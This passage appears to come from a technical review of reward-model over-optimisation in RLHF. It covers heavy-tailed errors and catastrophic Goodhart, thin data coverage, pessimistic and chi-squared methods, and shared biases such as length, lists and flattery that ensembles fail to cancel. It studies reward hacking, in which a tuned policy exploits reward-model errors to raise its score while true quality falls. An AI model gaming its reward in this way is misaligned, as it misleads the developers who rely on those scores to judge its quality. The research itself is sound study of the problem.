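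The proof, like the earlier example of a rare 10,000-point error, makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time has an average score about 15 points higher, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces responses scoring above one million once in 100,000 times gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point gain would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

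Almost all of the policy's other responses are unchanged, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays about the same as at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no real improvement catastrophic Goodhart. In the uneven example, by contrast, the true reward ended well below its starting level.

They also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, when both are normal with a variance of 1, the policy's true reward equals 1/β.

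The negative theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, and then the true reward might grow too. They think the bad outcome is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. A policy can then raise its score by making its few extreme responses more extreme, and it loses little if the rest get worse.

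Best-of-n is less vulnerable because it can't make a rare response more than n times as likely. If the starting policy produces a response once in 100 million samples, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in 100,000 tries. Zhang and colleagues proved that the proxy reward under best-of-n grows only as a power of log n if the tails are no heavier than those of a stretched exponential, exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Best-of-n therefore avoids unlimited proxy rewards at a tiny KL divergence, but its true reward can still fall back to the starting policy's average.

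To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, which is a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

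This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in those two models. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and a sample of 16,000 would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one response in 100 million. PPO could still make the affected responses common.

### Which errors give a shortfall, a plateau or a fall

An imperfect proxy need not cause any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, and best-of-n chooses exactly the same responses as it would with the true reward. For other kinds of error, and for true rewards within a limited range, best-of-n behaves as follows:

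| Error in the proxy reward | Shortfall as n grows | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every response | none | rises as it would without error |
| Normal, independent of quality | widens | keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, independent of quality | widens | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | widens | rises, then falls back towards the starting average |
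| Normal, largest for the worst responses | widens | can fall below the starting average |

With real reward models, falls in true quality at practical values of n seem to be uncommon but severe. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than the average response. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, accuracy fell from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

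These tests can't rule out a later fall in the other combinations. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little influence on best-of-n until n approaches 1,000, so true quality could rise over 32 samples and still fall in larger searches.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality don't explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in Gao's proxy reward models most likely depended on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the two models Kwa and colleagues tested.

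A reward model's errors can depend on quality in two ways that lead to the same curve. The model may systematically overrate certain bad responses, or it may score them without bias but with a large chance error, as in the uneven example. Chance error could be larger for bad responses if they are rare in the preference data, because few comparisons then include them. Scores from a second reward model, fitted to fresh comparisons, could show which is happening.

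## The case that thin data coverage is the cause

A reward model can be accurate on common responses but badly wrong on rare ones, because few comparisons include the rare ones. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-optimisation to this weakness, since tuning moves the policy towards responses that the preference data barely cover. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) expresses the same idea in a formula for the reward model's error, which depends on how much information the comparisons provide about each response.

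### A response compared only once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it an infinite score, as it did in the earlier example for the response that won all ten of its comparisons.

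A response compared only once gets an unbounded score if it wins, so a response with a 20% true chance of winning would get one a fifth of the time. When many responses are each compared only once, at least one is almost certain to get an unbounded score. If ten responses with a true reward of 0 were each compared once with the best response, the chance that at least one of them would win is 96%.

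A KL penalty can't help when the third response's score is infinite, because the optimal policy then puts all its probability on that response for every positive β. If the starting policy chose the three responses equally often, tuning would lower the average true reward from 0.33 to 0.

If the third response kept its share of the comparisons, more data would eventually correct the error. Zhu and colleagues shrink that share as the dataset grows, so that M comparisons include the third response about once and the error remains possible at every sample size. The chance that the response appears exactly once is then about 37%, and the chance that it appears exactly once and wins is about 10%. They argue that this setup resembles preference data with about as many quantities to learn as comparisons.

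Real reward models have finite scores because developers stop training them, often after a single pass through the data. The three-response case suggests why stopping early works. If all scores start equal, one gradient step over the whole dataset makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response would have about 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of 461, while the third would have a net of 1. The third response, with its single lucky win, would overtake the first only with further training.

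Iterative data smoothing, the proposed remedy, allows longer training by moving every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction after each pass. A pair with many comparisons strongly influences the model, which learns the observed win rate before the labels change much. A pair with one comparison has little influence, so its label drifts towards 50% and the pair's two scores stay close together.

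They tested the method on small simulated problems with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses, and then on language models, where a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled comparisons at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. They kept the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss, but a policy tuned with PPO against the ordinary one still over-optimised within a few thousand steps. When the policy was tuned against the smoothed reward model, the gold reward kept rising.

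That is good evidence that how developers fit the reward model affects over-optimisation, but weaker evidence that thin coverage is the cause, because smoothing also softens noisy labels on common kinds of response. Zhu and colleagues blame variance in the preference data for both overfitting and over-optimisation, but say bias may also contribute.

### The error bound for linear rewards

Language models almost never produce the same long response twice, so the number of comparisons per response is a poor measure of coverage. In their earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by features instead. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, and they estimate the weights by maximum likelihood.

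Let v be the difference between the features of a response and those of a reference response. With high probability, the error in the estimated difference between their rewards is at most about

c · √(d/M) · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The first factor, c, grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because a comparison with an almost certain winner provides very little information. The second is the usual sampling rate, which halves when M quadruples. The third is the coverage term. Σ is a d-by-d matrix that measures how much the features differed within the compared pairs, averaged over all M comparisons.

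Suppose one feature differs by one unit, up or down at random, in every comparison, and another does so in 1% of them. The diagonal entries of Σ are then 1 and 0.01. The coverage term is 1 for a response that differs from the reference by one unit of the first feature, and √(1/0.01) = 10 for a response that differs by one unit of the second. The rare feature's error is therefore ten times as large, as if the developers had collected a hundredth of the data. The term also grows in proportion to distance, so it is 50 for a response with five extra units of the rare feature.

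Such errors can make the true reward fall. Suppose each unit of a feature lowers the true reward by 0.1, and that 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons vary it by one unit between otherwise similar responses. The feature's estimated weight would have a standard error of about 0.063 and a 6% chance of being positive. With 100 such features, about six would have the wrong sign. A policy could keep raising its score by adding more of those six features, and each added unit would lower the true reward by 0.1. If all 100,000 comparisons had varied a feature, the standard error of its weight would be 0.0063 and a wrong sign would be almost impossible.

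### Why pessimism can succeed where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which plain maximum likelihood fails however many comparisons developers collect. It has four responses and two features that matter:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B in all but one of the M comparisons, which gives an accurate estimate of the second feature's weight, 0.1. They compare B with C once, and this is the only evidence about the first feature, whose true weight is −1. B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward chooses A or B, both of which are at least one point worse than D. The expected loss stays above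 0.1 however often labellers compare A with B.

A pessimistic method chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, whereas an ordinary method chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. With C as the reference response, the uncertainty about D shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, even though no labeller ever judged D, because D differs from C only in the second feature. A and B also differ from C in the first feature, whose coverage term of √M cancels the 1/√M. Their uncertainty therefore never shrinks, and a large enough deduction for uncertainty rules them out at every sample size. As a result, the loss of the pessimistic policy tends to zero.

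The general argument is short. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for its estimated reward, let π* be any good policy, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is the overestimate for the chosen policy, and optimisation favours policies with large overestimates. The overestimate stays small only if the data cover every policy the optimiser might choose.

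Now let L(π) be a lower bound that holds for all policies at once, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*).

With a pessimistic method, only the uncertainty about the good policy matters, so the data need to cover only that policy. Researchers call this requirement single-policy coverage. It is much easier to meet than all-policy coverage, which requires data on every candidate policy, because the data need not include bad responses that the good policy would never give. However, a pessimistic method will usually pass over an excellent response if the data contain little evidence about it.

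Pessimism requires believable confidence bounds, which are hard to calculate for neural networks. It also requires bounded rewards. In the simulations of iterative data smoothing, a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood over-optimised too. Zhu and colleagues suspect that unbounded rewards were responsible, since subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite reward leaves it infinite.

Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, which has to fit the comparisons reasonably well while giving that policy as low a score as possible. This avoids explicit confidence bounds. They prove that the resulting policy approaches the quality of any policy that the data cover. Under some conditions on the reward models, the method is equivalent to direct preference optimisation (DPO) with an extra term that trains the policy to imitate a baseline, such as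 the preferred responses in the data.

They illustrate the imitation term with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a starting policy that gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data consist of one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. As in the example from Rafailov and colleagues, DPO leaves the third response's probability undetermined. A policy that gives the first and third responses 50% each fits the comparison perfectly, yet it lowers the average true reward from 0.675 to 0.5. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the first response.

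### KL and chi-squared limits

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also keeps the policy near the data, and Zhu and colleagues regard it as an approximate form of pessimism. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty is too weak because KL divergence does not measure how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

Assume that the compared responses came from the starting policy π₀. A good fit to the comparisons then means a small root-mean-square error ε under π₀, once we shift the error e to average zero. The average size of the error under the tuned policy is

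E_π[|e|] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · |e|] ≤ √C · ε, where C = E_π₀[(π/π₀)²].

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The coverage coefficient C equals 1 for the starting policy and grows as the tuned policy concentrates on rarer responses. It differs from the chi-squared divergence between the two policies only by a constant, so limiting that divergence directly limits the error.

A small root-mean-square error isn't enough to show that limiting the KL divergence K works just as well. The earlier bound on the shortfall, s√(2K), assumes light-tailed errors of scale s under the starting policy, and the root-mean-square error can be small even when the error is large on a response that the starting policy rarely gives.

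Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses and 1,000 comparisons. A safe response has a starting probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a starting probability of 1 in 2,000 each, and one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a true reward of 0. There is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the developers can't tell which of the two is the good one and may guess wrong.

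If they do, the root-mean-square error is only 0.032, because the two misjudged responses are so rare. A policy that always gives the overrated response has an error of 1. Its KL divergence is 7.6 nats, so substituting 0.032 for s would give a bound of 0.12, far below the actual error. The coverage coefficient C is 2,000, so √C · ε is 1.4, which does bound the error.

With a weight of β = 0.032, the ideal KL-penalised policy gives the overrated response more than 99.9% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to almost zero. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight keeps the overrated response below 1% and raises the true reward to about 0.50. If the developers had guessed right, however, the KL penalty alone would have allowed a true reward of nearly 1, while using both penalties would still have given only about 0.50.

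A stronger KL penalty would also have worked here, since with β = 0.14 the true reward after a wrong guess is about 0.47. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no KL weight works well, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the overrated response also prevents useful changes. They prove that the imitation term of Liu and colleagues fails in that example too. The guarantee for that term needs a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

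The difference between the two divergences is easy to calculate for best-of-n. Its density over ranks is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its coverage coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, while its KL divergence grows only as log n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the same coefficient as their measure of coverage. The last two columns of this table give the upper limit on the average error of the selected response, as a multiple of the root-mean-square error under the starting policy:

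| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Limit for normal errors, √(2K) | Limit for any errors, √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 71 |

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the faster growth can happen. For some problems, the loss compared with the best policy is at least 0.95 · √(n·ε²/32), which grows with √n even when ε stays the same. For example, an ε of 0.05 is compatible with an error of a full point on one response in 400, if all the others have exact scores. Best-of-1,200 will draw such a response at least once in 95% of searches, and will choose it if the extra point takes it to the top of the ranking.

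These are worst cases, and a real reward model's errors may be spread more evenly. A developer who knows only the average error on held-out responses can't tell which column of the table applies. Aminian and colleagues recommend a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. They found that it reduces over-optimisation, particularly when the reward model is poor.

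Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the ideal policy make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the new method limits the increase to roughly a factor of ten. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C*/M), where C* is the comparison policy's own coverage coefficient. This is a single-policy guarantee, like those for pessimism. Getting this rate requires choosing β based on C*. A developer who doesn't know C* gets a weaker guarantee, proportional to C*/√M.

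### A guarantee without knowing the data distribution

The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the starting policy produced the compared responses. Developers often break this assumption by training on public datasets of responses from many other models, whose probabilities they can't calculate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption. Its method trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them give a reasonable probability, using disagreement between the policies in place of a confidence bound.

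The loss against any comparison policy provably shrinks as √(C*/M), even if the developer doesn't know C* or where the responses came from. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards within a fixed range, and a finite list of prompts and responses with a separate reward for each. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is so large for a language model that the bound gives no useful figure for real systems.

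In their experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The new method's win rate rose and levelled off. At their best points, the three methods with single-policy guarantees had these win rates:

| Starting model | Barla and colleagues | Chi-squared method | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
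| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The responses in the dataset came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, so the guarantees for the two older methods did not apply. The new method's guarantee did not strictly apply either. For a single prompt with 100 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 43 policies, but the experiments used two or three. Using more made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy then had less data. The results support pessimism as a practical remedy, but the theorem does not explain them. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a method of this kind can have the same guarantee for general policy classes.

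### A rival account, or unequal sample sizes?

In the formulas for linear rewards, thin coverage looks like ordinary sampling error. A feature that varies in 1% of 100,000 comparisons has the same error as one that varies in all of 1,000 comparisons, so we can replace N in the σ/√N rule with an effective sample size that differs from response to response. The uneven-error example, in which chance errors on 1% of responses made the true reward fall, fits this description. So does Kleywegt and Shapiro's three-option problem, where the sample has too few draws of a rare event. On this reading, coverage explains where the sampling error is large, and more comparisons of the same kind would shrink it everywhere.

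Huang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation is distinct from overfitting. They call it "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon" because developers can't observe the effect of choosing a response that the data do not cover. As evidence, they point out that collecting feedback on the policy's new responses reduces the problem. But new feedback would also help if over-optimisation were a form of overfitting, because it would raise the effective sample size where it is lowest.

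Cases where the effective sample size is zero give a better argument for treating coverage as a rival explanation. Suppose each extra 100 words adds one point of true reward up to 300 words and takes one point away after that, but all the compared responses have at most 300 words. A reward model that fits a straight line will give a 600-word response a score of 6, while its true reward is 0. A million more comparisons of short responses would make the line more exact but leave the score at 6. As in the dosing example, the error comes from the shape of the model, so a second model fitted to fresh comparisons would repeat it.

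The linear bound does not capture this. Length varies in every comparison, so the bound counts it as a well-covered direction and the 600-word score as reliable. The bound can convert coverage into an effective sample size only because it assumes that a feature has the same value per unit everywhere. When Zhu and colleagues drop this assumption, their bound gains a term that does not shrink as the data grow. That term may be a weakness of the proof, since they also show that the true reward function minimises the expected loss even when it is not linear. But so does any other function that predicts the same preferences for the compared responses, and such a function can differ from the true reward function on every other response.

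Confidence bounds from the straight-line model would be just as misleading, so pessimism based on them would also lead to the 600-word response. A chi-squared limit would still help, because it depends on how rarely the starting policy writes 600 words and requires no assumption about the shape of the reward.

Unequal sample sizes are the more natural way to interpret best-of-n, because it can only return responses that the starting policy already gives. If labellers compare responses from the same policy, even rare flaws will eventually appear as they make more comparisons, though perhaps not soon enough to matter. Developers would need about 500,000 pairwise comparisons to see a flaw 100 times if it affects one response in 10,000.

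Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. At a KL divergence of 30 nats, a typical response is about ten trillion times as likely as it was under the starting policy, and no affordable dataset from that policy would contain many like it. Whether the reward model has to extrapolate depends on which changes produced the divergence. Thirty nats can come from hundreds of small changes in wording, each common in the comparisons, or from a single new behaviour that never appeared in them.

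## The case that reward models share errors which data do not remove

If labellers favour long answers, every reward model fitted to their choices will overrate length, and a policy can exploit that error in any of them. On this account, much of what a policy exploits is bias shared across reward models, so neither fresh samples nor averaging the models will remove it.

### Where shared errors come from

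Labellers may reward responses that only appear good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that labellers systematically favour responses that agree with the user. A reward model could predict these choices perfectly and still be wrong about quality.

A reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. Suppose people like bullet points in recipes and dislike them in letters of condolence, but the model can give bullet points only one value. If most prompts ask for recipes, that value will be positive, and a tuned policy will put bullet points in letters of condolence. As with the straight line in the dosing example, more data would not help. Larger models can represent more, which may be one reason the larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments gave better results.

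The third source is the pretrained language model from which developers build the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. It ranked possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" by the scores each model gave them. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to "Freedom" (Llama) and "Love" (Gemma).

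The researchers found the same difference in the language models' word probabilities before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The difference persisted across two preference datasets and was hard to remove with more data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the preference data are the same.

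Where the labels don't determine the reward, the base model helps determine it. Reward models with the same base share the resulting error. Combining reward models with different bases could cancel some of this error, but it would not correct for labellers who reward length.

### Length bias

To separate length from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier without adding substance. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They then tested four reward models, all trained on one public collection of comparisons, and three language models acting as judges. The models favoured the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the list version 89.5% of the time. Across the five features, their choice differed from the human majority's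 in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being the people's choice and +0.36 with being the reward model's choice.

The training labels favoured lists less strongly than the models did. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two responses used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn this moderate preference into a near-certain one without making any further error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. If the reward model adds 0.64 points to every response with a list, that response scores higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, and a policy tuned hard enough will always write lists.

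Some of this may not be error. People mostly agreed with the reward models about lists. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. A preference for length is an error only where the extra text adds nothing.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older reward model favoured wordy correct answers over concise ones, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised length. Length bias therefore varies between reward models, and developers can change it with targeted training data. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always labelled as worse, the rate of conflict with human majorities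 fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### A fall in quality with no sampling error

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how a bias of this kind can lower true quality. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which could be polish or length:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
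|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it gives the highest reward to C, which has the lowest quality. Because C is rare under the starting policy, proxy reward and true quality are still positively correlated there. A policy that maximises the proxy produces only C, which lowers average quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

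Working out the ideal policy for several weights β of the KL penalty gives the whole curve:

| β | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality improves at first because the policy replaces B with A. Once B has almost disappeared, further optimisation mainly replaces A with C, and quality falls. This over-optimisation occurs without any sampling error. If labellers' choices followed the proxy reward, reward models fitted to five separate, very large datasets would all give C the highest score.

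### Averaging models with correlated errors

Developers can test for shared error with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine. Suppose each of J models has an error with variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

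s² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J].

If the errors are independent, as the sampling-error account predicts for refits on fresh data, ρ is 0 and averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.2s². If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.2s² + 0.4s² = 0.6s², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5s².

When a reward model picks the best of 1,000 equally good responses and its errors are normal with standard deviation s, it overrates the winner by 3.24s on average. Averaging five such models reduces this to 1.45s if their errors are independent, but only to 2.51s if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. At that correlation, averaging an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 2.29s.

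### Ensembles that differ only in their random seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled 46,000 comparisons, and they trained five smaller reward models on all of them. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

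- The mean rule takes the average of the five scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance among the five scores.

Suppose a response deserves 1 point, and one model gives it 3 while the other four give it 1. The mean is 1.4, the lowest score is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, is 1.08. If all five models give the response 3 points, all three scores are 3. The last two scores are pessimistic, but they protect only against errors on which the models differ.

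With best-of-n and correct labels, all three rules prevented over-optimisation for up to 12,500 samples, and final gold rewards were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The improvement rose to up to 75%, but the mean rule now over-optimised, while the other two did not. The mean rule may have failed because all five models learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging can't cancel an error that those labels caused in every model.

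With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Eliminating it with a single reward model trained on the noisy labels required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

These results are good evidence that much of the exploitable error in this setup depended on the random seed. They are weaker evidence about human preference data because a gold model, rather than people, labelled the data, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

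### Ensembles that differ in their pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and varied the base model too. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch, each with its own random seed and its own sample of text from the same source. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. (For the last task they used labels of factual consistency instead of preferences.)

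On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on summaries that one of them had selected. Best-of-64 selection raised the selecting model's score by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when the summaries were scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when they were scored by models with different pretraining. About 11% of the apparent gain depended on the fine-tuning seed, and another 13% on the pretraining. The other 76% could be real improvement, an error common to all 25 models, or a mixture of the two.

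Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model. When a larger reward model judged the best-of-64 summaries, their win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, which moved the policies further. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score on the assistant task, with the smallest reward models and the mean rule:

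| Reward used in training | KL penalty weight 0.05 | KL penalty weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five models, same pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty made the responses worse in all three cases, but much less so with different pretraining. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the same change improved all three scores.

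The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could have missed errors that came from those data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, as a judge. They found more over-optimisation with this judge than with the larger reward model. We would expect this if reward models trained on the same labels share errors, although the two judges could also differ for other reasons.

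Several failures persisted even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. On the assistant task, the share of responses formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few specific claims is less likely to contain a mistake. Every member rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not help.

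These failures probably have different origins. Labellers had chosen slightly longer summaries, so the length error may have started with their choices. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so labellers showed no obvious preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that, far from the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. That would be a problem of data coverage as well as a shared error.

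### Agreement does not rule out shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why ensembles miss such failures. In the simplest version of their analysis, model j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all J models and the uⱼ are independent of c and of each other. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

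expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance among the J scores for a response. The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Suppose five models have Var(c) = 0.5 and Var(u) = 0.5. Their average error has a variance of 0.6 and their disagreement is 0.4. If Var(c) is 0.9 and Var(u) is 0.1, disagreement drops to 0.08 but the variance of the average error rises to 0.92. The second group looks far more reliable and is less so.

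They also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Let q(y) be the true quality of response y and eⱼ(y) the error of model j. For any function h,

q(y) + eⱼ(y) = [q(y) + h(y)] + [eⱼ(y) − h(y)].

The left side is the score that developers see. The right side gives the same score in a different case, where the true quality is q + h and every model's error is lower by h. If five reward models all give flattery an extra point, their scores are the same as if flattery were really worth a point. Only information from outside the ensemble, such as a checkable answer or new human judgements, can distinguish the two cases.

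For best-of-n, the bound for an ensemble has almost the same form as the earlier KL bound, but applies to the error that remains after averaging. If this error is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v·log n) on average, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. For n = 1,000 and s = 1, this limit is 1.66 for five models with independent errors and 2.88 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. As in the earlier argument for SAA, the chosen response is worse than the best candidate by at most twice this limit on average.

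Afrin and Shihab then audited five real reward models from three families, using a sixth as the measure of quality. Averaging a group of four reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would, which implies that their errors had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6. With best-of-32, the group overrated its chosen responses by 33% less than a single model did for one policy and by 46% less for another, but the loss in quality relative to the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

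The figure of 1.5 may be too low. If the sixth model underrates a response, all the others appear to overrate it, so the sixth model's mistakes look like errors the others share. Using two independent measures of quality would solve this, but two candidate measures had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

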